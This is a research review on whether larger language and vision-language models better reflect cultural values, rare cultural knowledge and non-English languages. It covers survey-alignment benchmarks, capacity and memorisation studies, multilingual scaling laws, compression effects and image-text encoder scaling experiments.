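The score also accounts for the order of the answers, so it penalizes mistaking "agree" for "strongly agree" less than mistaking it for "strongly disagree". It ranges from 0 to 1, and its correlation with a Jensen-Shannon score is between 0.86 and 0.93, depending on the model.

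Agreement rose with model size in the Qwen2.5 family across all the countries, except for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The researchers give exact scores for China and Germany, with the questions asked in English and in the local language.

| Parameters (billions) | China, in English | China, in Chinese | Germany, in English | Germany, in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.719 | 0.706 | 0.736 | 0.733 |
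| 1.5 | 0.757 | 0.743 | 0.768 | 0.762 |
| 3 | 0.761 | 0.772 | 0.740 | 0.776 |
| 7 | 0.796 | 0.817 | 0.823 | 0.802 |
| 14 | 0.816 | 0.843 | 0.860 | 0.847 |
| 72 | 0.827 | 0.844 | 0.854 | 0.882 |

This comparison covers six sizes within one model family, so it is much stronger evidence for an effect of size than the LLaVA results. Most of the improvement occurs among the smaller models. With English questions, going from 14 to 72 billion parameters raises the score by 0.012 for China and lowers it by 0.006 for Germany.

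It is less clear that the larger models know more about China or Germany. For these scores, Liu and colleagues did not name a country in the prompts and asked only how "humans may respond". When they told the models in English to answer as someone from the country, the score changed by less than 0.01 at every size. The larger Qwen2.5 models are therefore better at predicting how people in general answer surveys, and perhaps at writing sensible percentages, but they barely use the country's name.

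Larger models may make more use of a culture's language. Asking in Chinese lowered the scores of the two smallest models by about 0.014 and raised those of the four larger ones by 0.011 to 0.027. This fits Sabir and colleagues' claim that larger models pick up more of the culture that comes with a language. Asking in German showed no such trend, raising the scores of the 3-billion and 72-billion-parameter models and lowering those of the other four. Of the 12 changes, only the 72-billion model's improvement in German was statistically significant.

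Some newer models respond much more to the country's name. GPT-5's score for China rose from 0.835 to 0.895 when the prompt told it to answer as a Chinese person. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's size, but size may not be the reason. Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, R1 and V3, have the same number of parameters and differ mainly in R1's training for reasoning, yet with the same prompt R1 scored 0.863 for China and V3 scored 0.828.

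### Judging offensive language and choosing between pictures

Values also affect practical judgments, such as whether a comment is offensive. In *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on comments in Arabic and Bengali. The table shows the models' F1 scores before any cultural prompting or fine-tuning. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms.

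| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic hate speech | 23.2 | 53.3 |
| Arabic offensive language | 38.7 | 76.9 |
| Bengali racism | 50.7 | 35.3 |
| Bengali threats | 45.7 | 30.7 |

The larger model gains 34 points on average in Arabic and loses 15 in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues conclude that scaling up a model is not the same as improving its cultural awareness.

The Bengali result may reflect how readily each model flags comments more than what it knows. Of the 999 comments in each test, only 48 were racist in one and 70 were threats in the other, so a model that flags too many or too few gets a low score even if it understands them. When the researchers added general instructions on how anthropologists compare cultures, the 70-billion-parameter model's score on threats fell to zero because it correctly flagged none of them. The instructions are unlikely to have removed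 its knowledge of Bengali. The two models also come from different releases of Llama, so they differ in tuning as well as size.

The most recent survey test for vision-language models is *ValueGround* (Wang, Leiter and colleagues, 2026), which turns the two opposite answers to each of 224 survey questions into a pair of nearly identical pictures. One question asks whether having children is a duty to society. The model sees the question, a country's name and the two pictures, and has to choose the picture that better fits the country's average answer. Guessing would be right half the time.

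Six models averaged 72.8 percent when they chose between written answers and 62.6 percent when they chose between pictures. Trouble reading the pictures explains only part of the drop. On questions where a model could correctly match both pictures to the written answers, the averages were still 64.9 percent with pictures and 72.6 percent with text. As on some of the factual benchmarks, models fail to apply to pictures some of what they get right in text, so a larger language model might improve captions less than text-only surveys suggest.

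Wang and colleagues did not test any model at more than one size. The three open models in their study are too close in size to show much about the effect of size, and their scores do not rise steadily with it. With written answers, Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model scored 72.8 percent, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 72.7 and Gemma-3-27B scored 68.5. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest overall, at 80.0 percent with text and 70.2 with pictures, but Google has not published its size.

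### Tests of holistic and analytic thinking

Surveys measure what people believe, while Sabir and colleagues' claim is about how they reason. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, used several psychological tests of reasoning and found GPT and ERNIE to be more holistic in Chinese than in English. The tests measure whether people attribute behaviour to personality or situation, how they judge arguments in which formal logic and intuition can conflict, and how likely they think things are to change. Nisbett's theory predicts that holistic thinkers will give more weight to the situation, rely less on formal logic and expect more change.

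*A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly different* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the researchers ran each measure 100 times in each language on GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5. Repetition makes the answers to a given question more certain, but it gives little evidence of how the models would answer other questions. Sun and Wang, who found no overall effect of language in their own version of the tests, point out that the original had only 12 questions about behaviour, and four each about logic and change.

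Sun and Wang's version also has a flaw that may have hidden an effect. In their test about behaviour, the prompts told the models to respond as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. A model that followed this instruction well would give Chinese-style answers in English too, which would shrink the difference between languages. Three of the eight models still answered differently in the two languages, more than on any other test. Sun and Wang's results therefore leave open whether the original effect was an accident.

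Results from psychological tests of AI-generated images fit even less well with the theory that models absorb the habits of their makers' countries. Hu and colleagues compared image generators as well as text models, and OpenAI's DALL-E 3 produced pictures with significantly stronger holistic features than Baidu's iRAG. Under the theory, the Chinese model's pictures should have been more holistic.

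The tests in these studies are the closest match to what Sabir and colleagues call cultural reasoning patterns, but none of the studies compares different sizes of one model. Researchers could give the same tests to the six Qwen2.5 models in both languages at little cost to see whether the gap between languages widens with model size.

### Whether agreement with an average is fidelity

A model can match a country's average answer without representing its people, because people in every country disagree. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, measured this disagreement using cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology. It uses the correlations between every pair of respondents' answers to calculate how much of the variation a single shared pattern can explain. This share is close to 1 when everyone answers alike and low when people answer in unrelated ways.

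The researchers had ten models answer 146 survey questions, each in six wordings, on behalf of people in ten countries. Five of the countries, including the United States and Peru, are ethnically diverse, and the other five, including Japan and Germany, are less so. The researchers subtracted the share for human respondents from the share for the models, so a positive result means the models agree with one another more than people do. They also counted how often the models' consensus answer matched the human one. The table shows four of the 12 topics.

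| Topic | Same consensus answer, diverse countries (%) | Same consensus answer, less diverse (%) | Extra agreement, diverse countries | Extra agreement, less diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 80 | 88 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Religious values | 100 | 80 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Science and technology | 36 | 48 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Well-being | 44 | 36 | −0.03 | −0.31 |

On corruption and religion, the models usually get the typical answer right but leave out much of the disagreement around it, so their answers can reasonably be called stereotypes. On science and technology, they agree with each other on answers that mostly differ from the human ones. Liu and colleagues left the well-being questions out of their own study because those questions ask about experiences a model doesn't have, such as going without food in the past year.

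Pothugunta and Lalor also divided the models into seven larger ones, from 32 billion parameters to GPT-4o, and three smaller ones, including two Qwen models with 7 billion. The larger models generally showed more agreement relative to people, especially when they answered for the diverse countries. They plot this result for each model but give no averages for the two groups.

More agreement in larger models is a benefit only where the models had too little of it. On corruption, it would take them further from a real population. This part of the analysis also looked at one model at a time, so it measured agreement between a model's answers to different wordings of the same question. A larger model whose answers change less with the wording is more reliable, but no better at representing people who disagree. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, one of the larger models, was also the furthest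 from the human consensus on several topics.

Models can exaggerate the differences between countries as well as understate the differences within them. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave eight models a 24-question survey based on the work of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who scored national cultures on dimensions such as individualism. The models answered as people from six countries, 50 times for each. Scores from GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 varied most from country to country, and Luther and Brown think these models exaggerated the differences. The older GPT-4 came closest to the real scores overall.

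Size did not guarantee accuracy here either. When the prompt named a country, the answers from Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, moved further from that country's real scores in five of the six cases. When answering as French people, all eight models scored closer to the United States than to France. They may have learned a general, mostly American picture of a Western country.

A model can also score well by giving answers that are not specific to any country. Liu and colleagues averaged the human answers from all the countries and checked how well this world average matched each country. It matched most countries better than the models did, and Aya-23-35B, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 did not beat it for any country. A model could therefore raise its score for China considerably just by moving towards the world average. The larger Qwen2.5 models may have done this, since naming the country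 made so little difference to their results.

The common scoring methods miss some of these faults. Similarity scores can favour a bland model, as the invented example showed. *ValueGround* has the opposite weakness. It counts only which end of the scale a country's average is closer to, so a model that treated everyone in a country as holding the same view could score 100 percent. Wang and colleagues warn that these labels leave out the diversity of views within a population.

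A fairer test would compare how much a model's answers differ between countries with how much people's answers differ. Suppose 60 percent of people in one country agree with a statement and 40 percent in another do. A model that predicts 50 percent for both misses the difference, and one that predicts 90 and 10 percent exaggerates it into a stereotype, although both get the average across the two countries right. Running this test on several sizes of one model would show whether larger models come closer to the real 20-point gap or overshoot it. The same comparison could be made for how image captions change between languages.

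## Why more parameters might help with rare cultural patterns

Sabir and colleagues suggest that greater capacity helps a model reproduce cultural styles, but they don't explain how. Research on how models store facts offers a possible mechanism. Training lowers the average error over all the data, so a pattern that appears a thousand times affects training far more than one that appears once. If a model can't store every pattern, the common ones take up most of its capacity. A larger model has room for rarer ones, which might include the name of a Polish soup or the way Japanese speakers describe a beach.

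### A toy example

Suppose the training data contains 1,000 facts, each taking 10 bits to store (one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). The second most common fact appears half as often as the first, the third appears a third as often, and so on. Word frequencies in real text roughly follow this pattern. A model with limited storage lowers its average error most by storing the most common facts.

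| Storage (bits) | Facts stored | Share of all appearances covered (%) | Share of the rarest 500 facts stored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 69 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 79 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 88 | 0 |
| 8,000 | 800 | 97 | 60 |

The first two doublings in size improve overall coverage but add none of the rarest 500 facts, while the third adds most of them. A benchmark of rare facts could therefore show no effect of size over the first two doublings and a large effect at the third.

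More training exposure can have the same effect as more storage. A model with 1,000 bits can store only the 100 most common facts, so it misses the 150th. It would store that fact if it had 1,500 bits, or if the fact appeared slightly more than 1.5 times as often, which would move it into the top 100.

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on a mix of 320,000 invented biographies and ordinary web text. The smallest models recalled almost none of the biographies, but accuracy jumped above 60 percent once size passed a threshold. The threshold was lower when biographies made up more of the data.

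Even after training long enough to see each biography about 3,000 times, a 70-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 20 percent of the data. The same design learned most of them when their share was higher, so the model had enough capacity. According to the researchers' theory, it used that capacity for web text instead, because doing so reduced the average error more.

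The theory also predicts how often a fact must appear before a model learns it:

threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

Here M is the model's capacity and α is the exponent of the power law for error on the web text. The researchers measured α as 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. Their experiment gave 1.152, which means a model twice as large can learn facts 2.2 times as rare. The researchers also found a similar pattern in the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, using Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often a fact appears.

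### Bits per parameter and the recall of rare facts

It is hard to measure how much knowledge a model can store from ordinary text, because nobody knows how many bits of knowledge the text contains. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by training models on invented biographies whose information content they could calculate. Models that saw each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, across many sizes and designs. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter.

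Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random sequences in *How much do language models memorize?* and obtained a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They counted everything a model retained about the sequences, while Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.785 bits per parameter for its own models, so the number depends on the model and the training. In all three studies, capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

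Models store less useful knowledge when their training data also contains useless text. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven junk tokens for every useful one, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 if the model saw each fact 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 if it saw each fact 1,000 times. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Japanese script might act as a similar marker and help a model separate Japanese patterns from others, although the experiment did not test languages.

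Before these experiments, researchers had studied the same question in models trained on real text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject and the answer of each trivia question. The 176-billion-parameter BLOOM model answered 25 percent of questions correctly when about 10 documents mentioned both, and more than 55 percent when about 10,000 did. In a similar test, people did best on the questions with the fewest such documents, so the rarer questions were not simply harder.

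To check that the documents caused the difference, the researchers retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model without the documents relevant to some of the questions. The retrained model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On rare questions, accuracy rose steadily but slowly with the logarithm of BLOOM's size. The researchers extrapolated that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people on these questions.

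Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, used 1,400 increasingly obscure questions to extend this work to newer models. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the logarithm of size accounted for 91 percent of the variation in accuracy. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted accuracy better than active parameters did. The same was true of the Qwen3.5 models on questions about Poland.

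The question selection probably makes the relationship look tighter than it is. Li dropped questions that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right, which removes some of the evidence against an effect of size. Larger models also tend to be trained on more data.

Newer models of a given size recalled no more of these facts than older ones. Their accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with the 1.29 points expected if factual recall had improved as fast as reasoning. Li argues that better training can make reasoning more compact, but a model has to store an arbitrary founding date because it can't work it out. If a descriptive style is more like a skill than a collection of facts, newer small models could learn it without more parameters.

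### Languages that share one model

Japanese captions compete for capacity with text in every other language, not just English. Adding languages to a model of fixed size often makes it worse at the ones it already had, an effect researchers call the curse of multilinguality.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured this in 774 training runs, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. They describe the loss, the error that training reduces, for a single language as

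L = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β

where K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the amount of text in that language. L∞ is the error that no amount of size or data removes, and the other letters are constants fitted to the runs. The second term is the part that a larger model reduces. If the number of languages grows by a factor r, this term stays the same only if N grows by r^(φ/α).

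The fitted φ is 0.11, so the need for capacity grows slowly as languages are added. The fitted ψ is −0.04, so training on many languages together helps each one a little, and each needs less text of its own. A model with four times as many languages needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total text to keep the same performance. The researchers also found that increasing the model's size reduced the penalty for extra languages more than increasing the data did.

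This supports the view that capacity matters, but not that it matters more for minority languages. The researchers fitted the same formula to each of eight languages and found similar coefficients. A larger model should therefore get better at English too, so the gap between English and Japanese won't necessarily shrink.

In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) varied the total number of parameters while keeping the number of active parameters about the same. They trained models on 12 or 200 languages and compared the loss on the 12 shared languages after the models had seen the same amount of text in each. Training on 200 languages instead of 12 raised the loss by 0.0796 in an ordinary model, 0.0321 in a model with 16 experts and 0.0135 in one with 32. The increase was 83 percent smaller with 32 experts than in the ordinary model. In repeated runs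 at one size, the reduction ranged from 66 to 84 percent.

Extra experts helped the 200-language models more than the 12-language models on a grammar test, but less on two common-sense tests. If the same holds for cultural patterns, extra capacity might improve a model's Japanese word order more than its ability to reason in a Japanese way.

Averages can also hide declines in individual languages. When Dag and colleagues expanded a model from 50 languages to 200, restoring the average loss on the original 50 took 1.92 times the compute. At that point the model was still worse than before on 32 of the 50, and restoring all of them took 2.32 times the compute.

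It is not certain that limited capacity causes the curse of multilinguality. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026), a study of models that convert informal spellings to standard ones, found that performance fell as languages were added, even when the total amount of data was fixed. The study could not separate the effect of reduced capacity per language from those of reduced exposure or interference between languages. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space a model needs to represent words from many languages consistently grows only logarithmically with the number of languages. In practice, quality still fell, by an amount that depended on data, compute and the test. Better training might therefore provide some of the gains that developers now get from larger models.

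### Shrinking a trained model

Compression studies reduce a model's capacity after training, so the training data stays the same. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits, while pruning removes parameters or sets them to zero. If rare patterns depend on spare capacity, compression should damage them first. Severe compression does reduce stored knowledge. In Allen-Zhu and Li's models, 8-bit parameters held as much knowledge as the original parameters, but 4-bit parameters held only about 0.7 bits of knowledge each.

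In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) tested 27 models with 0.35 to 14 billion parameters on 429 rare English words. When compressed to about 2.6 bits per parameter, the models below 2 billion parameters lost 20 to 67 percent of the definitions they had got right before. Most models above about 3 billion parameters lost few. Compression affected rare words more than common ones in all eight small models tested on both, and the difference was significant in six.

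The compressed models often kept using words they could no longer define. Before compression, a model with a billion parameters correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song, but afterward it wrote about taking "a dirge through Europe".

*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, by Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), reports the opposite result for facts about the world. They applied 11 compression methods to three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters and asked the models about famous and obscure subjects. After compression, the models were still most accurate on famous subjects, but they lost a larger share of their original accuracy on those subjects than on obscure ones. The pattern was less consistent on a second set of questions.

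Singh and colleagues point out that the two studies measure rarity differently and that the 8- and 9-billion-parameter models are in the range where they also found little damage to rare words. Guessing may also explain some of the difference, because if a model gets many obscure questions right by picking a likely answer, compression won't remove those correct answers. Even so, compression doesn't always remove the rarest knowledge first.

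The effects on languages are clearer, though they are small for Japanese. In *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, Soualhi (2026) reduced four recent models to 4 bits per parameter and gave them a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost in English and Japanese.

| Model | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4.3 | 5.8 |
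| Qwen 3.5 2B | 5.4 | 7.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | −0.2 | 3.9 |

All four lost more in Japanese, by about two points on average. Benchmarks like this may understate the damage. Singh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Marchisio and others in which compression lowered Japanese benchmark scores by 1.7 percent on average, while human ratings of answers to realistic prompts fell by 16 percent. In *Towards Inclusive NLP* (2025), pruning 40 percent of a 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOMZ model lowered accuracy by 3.1 percent in English, 4.8 percent in Arabic and 7.9 percent in Kannada, which has far less text online.

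Soualhi also used questions about everyday physical tasks that native speakers had written for their own cultures. Compression made almost no difference to scores on the Japanese questions. On the Yoruba questions, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model dropped from 54 to 40 percent, but each question had only two answers to choose from, so the model was close to guessing before compression. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen lost 1 point on Swahili questions written by native speakers and nearly 12 on translated ones. Knowledge of a culture in its own language may therefore take less capacity than moving between languages.

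Compressing a large model is an imperfect substitute for training a smaller one. Training can fit a small model's parameters to its limited size, whereas compression damages a model whose parameters have already been trained. These studies are therefore stronger evidence that compression easily harms performance in some languages than that a small model could never have learned them.

### Storing facts and generalising a style

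Most of this evidence is about storage, but Sabir and colleagues' claim is about generalising. A model that generalises a Japanese style applies it to pictures it has never seen. Morris and colleagues define the difference formally:

memorisation = H(X | Θ) − H(X | Θ, Θ̂)

H is the remaining uncertainty in bits, X is the training data, Θ is the process that produced the data and Θ̂ is the trained model. Memorisation is the information about the data that can be learned from the model but not from fully understanding the process. The process includes the tendency of Japanese captions to start with the location, but it mostly doesn't determine the exact words of one person's caption for one picture of zebras.

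More parameters should help more with storing cultural facts than with generalising a style. A small model should be able to name sushi but miss a village festival that appears in only a few hundred documents. A large model should name more such festivals, though it still can't name one that never appeared in training. With a style, a small model that has learned the pattern should apply it to any new photograph. A larger model should gain little unless the small one failed to learn the pattern or learned a cruder version of it.

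Such failures are possible, since Gu and colleagues found the same kind of threshold for a simple skill, calculating the slope of a line between two points, as for biographies. But a habit of describing things in a certain order takes up very little space. At 2 bits per parameter, a 12-billion-parameter model can hold 24 billion bits. Storing a separate yes-or-no choice about whether to start with the background for each of a million kinds of scene would take at most a million bits, or 0.004 percent of that. Japanese word order also appears in nearly every Japanese sentence, so it is not rare in the sense that matters here.

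If the capacity argument is right, model size should therefore have a clear effect on obscure cultural facts, as the Polish benchmarks show, but a much weaker effect on the basic order of a Japanese caption. Extra capacity could still help with subtler patterns, such as which scenes Japanese speakers describe by starting with the setting.

Larger models might even generalise less. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, models memorised their training text until they ran out of capacity, and only then began to generalise more. With the same data, a larger model reaches that point later. This probably matters little for current models as a whole, because their training data far exceeds what they can memorise. At 3.6 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model can hold about 3.6 gigabytes, while the 15 trillion tokens used to train one such model take up about 7 terabytes.

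A larger model can score higher because it has memorized more examples or because it has learned the style better. On COCO pictures, it could score closer to Japanese speakers because it has memorized more of the published Japanese captions for those pictures. Testing the models on photographs taken after their training would help to distinguish the two explanations. The larger model's advantage should shrink on the new photographs if it came from memorization and remain if it came from learning the style better.

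Low scores are also ambiguous, since a model may have knowledge that it doesn't express. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) looked for knowledge of mythology inside 18 open models. In roughly half to three quarters of cases, the knowledge was present in the model's internal representations but did not appear in its output.

### Whether extra capacity favours the dominant culture

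The same mechanism can work against smaller cultures. Extra capacity goes wherever it lowers the average error most, and English text contains rare facts too. In the toy example, the 100 facts that a model gains when its storage doubles could all be about American towns and television. Size also helps with common facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that even on questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest. A larger model could therefore know more about Japan than a smaller one does, yet have a wider gap between its knowledge of Japan and its knowledge of the United States.

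A larger model might also learn the patterns in its mostly English training data more precisely, and so default more strongly to American assumptions when a prompt doesn't specify a culture. The most direct evidence comes from *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which measured how differently models treat particular politicians, countries and companies. Larger models showed stronger biases than smaller ones, and prompts in English produced larger biases than prompts in Chinese or Russian. The study did not test picture descriptions.

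Other results show no consistent trend. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared InternVL3 models with 1, 8, 14 and 38 billion parameters and found that larger ones were not clearly closer to survey data. All four reversed the relationship between socioeconomic status and respect for authority that the surveys show, and the smallest did so most strongly. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) found no steady relationship between size and cultural position among three Qwen2.5 models, although it attributes this to the ten-question survey as much as to the models. On the GIMMICK benchmark's factual questions, though, the gap between the West and sub-Saharan Africa generally narrowed as models got larger.

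Large commercial models still understate cultural differences. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared how much answers vary between societies for models and for people. With English prompts, GPT-5 reproduced 47 percent of the human variation, Google's Gemini 43 percent, Anthropic's Claude 41 percent and the newer GPT-5.4 only 36 percent.

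## Training experiments that vary model size and data separately

To separate the effects of model size and training data, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) trained their own models instead of comparing released ones. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, they trained nine models, one for each combination of three model sizes and three amounts of data.

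The three datasets contained 1, 10 and 100 billion images from the web, each paired with text from the same page. The smaller sets were random samples of the largest, so all three had the same mix of languages and subjects. Every model trained on 100 billion examples, counting repeats, so models using the smallest set trained on each pair about 100 times and models using the largest trained on each pair about once.

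The models are image-text encoders, which do not generate text. Many vision-language models use one to process images. The image encoders in this experiment have roughly 86, 300 and 600 million parameters, and each has a text encoder of the same design. Even the largest is much smaller than the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

### Matching images with text

An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length. Training adjusts both encoders so that the two lists are similar when the text belongs to the picture. Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, give the error for one picture and one text as

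error = log(1 + exp(z(b − ts)))

where s is the similarity of the two lists, from −1 to 1, and t and b are numbers the model learns. The value of z is 1 if the text belongs to the picture and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose t is 10, b is 5 and the similarity is 0.8. The error is then 0.05 if the two belong together and 3.05 if they don't. Each training step adds up these errors for every combination of picture and text in a large batch.

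A trained encoder can name an object by comparing the picture with a list of labels, such as "stove", and picking the most similar one. Pouget and colleagues introduced a test that instead predicts which country a photograph comes from. They leave the image encoder unchanged and fit a linear formula that predicts the country from the numbers the encoder produces for the photograph. Wang and colleagues report a version that fits the formula on at most ten photographs per country. The formula can only succeed if the encoder already picks up features that differ between countries.

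### Guessing the country

Most of the evidence comes from Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items in 63 countries. The table gives the percentage of wrong guesses about where the photographs come from.

| Image encoder's parameters | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 million | 77.7 | 75.8 | 72.1 |
| 300 million | 63.6 | 64.1 | 58.3 |
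| 600 million | 64.6 | 59.1 | 53.7 |

Larger models and more data both reduce error. With 100 billion pairs, the largest model's error is 18.4 points below the smallest model's. Going from 1 to 100 billion pairs cuts the error by 5.6 points in the smallest model, 5.3 in the middle one and 10.9 in the largest, so the extra data helps the largest model about twice as much as either of the others.

The pattern is more regular on GeoDE, a collection of photographs of everyday objects from six world regions. There the same increase in data cuts the error in guessing the country by 1.4, 4.1 and 9.4 points, in order of model size, and the error in guessing the region by 1.9, 5.9 and 9.9 points.

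The benefit of size also depends on the amount of data. With 1 billion pairs, the largest model does slightly worse on Dollar Street than the middle one, but with 100 billion it does 4.6 points better. Someone who compared these two sizes only on the smallest dataset would conclude that size stops mattering beyond 300 million parameters.

Wang and colleagues trained each combination only once, so chance could account for some of the differences, though probably not the larger ones. Pouget and colleagues trained models of the smallest size three times on each of their datasets, and the 95 percent confidence intervals on the Dollar Street test were at most 0.6 points either way. Larger models might vary more.

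The largest model also divides each picture into 256 patches, while the other two use 196, but this too is unlikely to explain much. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) trained newer encoders of the same type, and going from 196 to 256 patches improved their smallest model's guesses by only 1.5 points.

### How cultural tests differ from ImageNet

The last tenfold increase in data, from 10 to 100 billion pairs, barely helps on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition with mostly Western pictures. It cuts the error there by 0.3, 1.2 and 0.7 points, in order of model size, compared with 3.7, 5.8 and 5.4 points on the Dollar Street location test. Across six cultural tests and three model sizes, the increase lowered the error in 16 of 18 cases. Wang and colleagues report a significant improvement on the cultural tests (p = .002) but not on the Western ones (p = .9).

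Less room for improvement on ImageNet does not seem to fully explain why error fell more on the Dollar Street location test. The largest model's error on the Dollar Street test fell from 59.1 to 53.7 percent, but its error in matching COCO captions to pictures, which started at almost the same level, fell only from 60.3 to 59.3 percent.

Increasing model size does not favour the cultural tests in this way. With 100 billion pairs, the largest model makes 36 percent fewer errors than the smallest on ImageNet and 26 percent fewer on the Dollar Street location test. Larger encoders are better at nearly everything, so a higher cultural score does not show that size helps with cultural tests in particular.

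Wang and colleagues argue that model size is not a bottleneck for cultural knowledge, because extra data still brought substantial gains. Their results don't support this well. With 100 billion pairs, going from the smallest model to the middle one cut the Dollar Street location error by 13.8 points. Increasing the data a hundredfold cut it by less than that at every model size. They also fitted a power law to each model's progress to estimate the error that would remain after unlimited training on the same data. For the smallest model with 100 billion pairs, this estimate was 70.2 percent. The middle model's measured error was already lower than that with 1 billion pairs.

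### Size or compute

The larger models in this experiment also used more compute. Wang and colleagues tested each model at several points in training, which allows a rough comparison at equal compute. The three models in the next table are within about 20 percent of the smallest one's compute, calculated by multiplying parameters by examples seen and allowing for the extra patches. All three learned from the set of 100 billion pairs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and the last column shows how often the model picked the right Telugu caption for a picture.

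| Image encoder's parameters | Examples seen (billions) | ImageNet | Dollar Street location | Telugu captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 million | 100 | 61.0 | 27.9 | 19.5 |
| 300 million | 33 | 69.3 | 40.5 | 23.8 |
| 600 million | 10 | 70.5 | 42.2 | 17.5 |

On the location test, the largest model is still 14 points ahead of the smallest, so its advantage does not come only from extra compute. On Telugu captions, the advantage disappears. Telugu appears on about 0.036 percent of the web pages, so by this point the largest model had trained on roughly 3.6 million Telugu pairs and the smallest on 36 million. For a rare language, using a fixed amount of compute for more examples can work better than using it for more parameters.

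### Japanese, Telugu and Maori

The Telugu scores come from a test in which a model must pick the right caption for a picture or the right picture for a caption. The test draws on a set of 3,600 pictures that native speakers captioned in 36 languages.

Increasing model size helps more with Japanese captions than with English ones. With 100 billion pairs, the error in picking a Japanese caption falls from 55.4 percent in the smallest model to 37.9 in the largest, while the English error falls only from 55.5 to 49.6. This fits the idea that extra capacity matters more outside English, even though Japanese is the second most common language in the data, with 8.8 percent of pages. However, Pouget and colleagues found that the non-English captions in this collection tend to be more detailed. English may therefore improve less because a vague caption can fit several pictures, which a larger model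 can't do much about.

Telugu shows how little size can do without enough varied data. The table gives the percentage of correct caption choices after full training.

| Image encoder's parameters | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 million | 1.9 | 12.9 | 19.5 |
| 300 million | 3.9 | 23.3 | 30.3 |
| 600 million | 3.6 | 26.9 | 34.7 |

All nine models were trained on about 36 million Telugu examples. In the first column, these were about 360,000 pairs repeated 100 times, and even the largest model learned almost nothing from them. In the last column, nearly all the examples were different, and the largest model's accuracy was 15 points higher than the smallest's. Training exposure therefore depends on how varied the examples are as well as how many a model is trained on.

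All nine models fail on Maori, with error rates between 98.9 and 99.6 percent when picking a Maori caption. Maori appears on 0.001 percent of pages, or about a million of the 100 billion pairs.

Wang and colleagues then changed the data for the middle-sized model. They raised the share of Maori, Telugu and five other rare languages to 1 percent each by repeating their examples, which reduced errors in these languages at least as much as doubling the parameters did. With the 100-billion set, the average error fell from 75.0 to 70.1 percent, slightly lower than the largest model's 70.9 percent with the original data. In Swahili, the middle-sized model's error in picking a caption fell from 79.5 to 65.8 percent, compared with 74.1 percent for the largest model.

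Maori improved too, but from a very low level. The model picked the right picture for a Maori caption 3.8 percent of the time, up from 0.4 percent, after seeing each Maori pair roughly a thousand times. The change slightly worsened performance in other languages. The error in picking a picture for a Japanese caption rose from 58.4 to 61.4 percent, while the ImageNet error rose by only 0.3 points.

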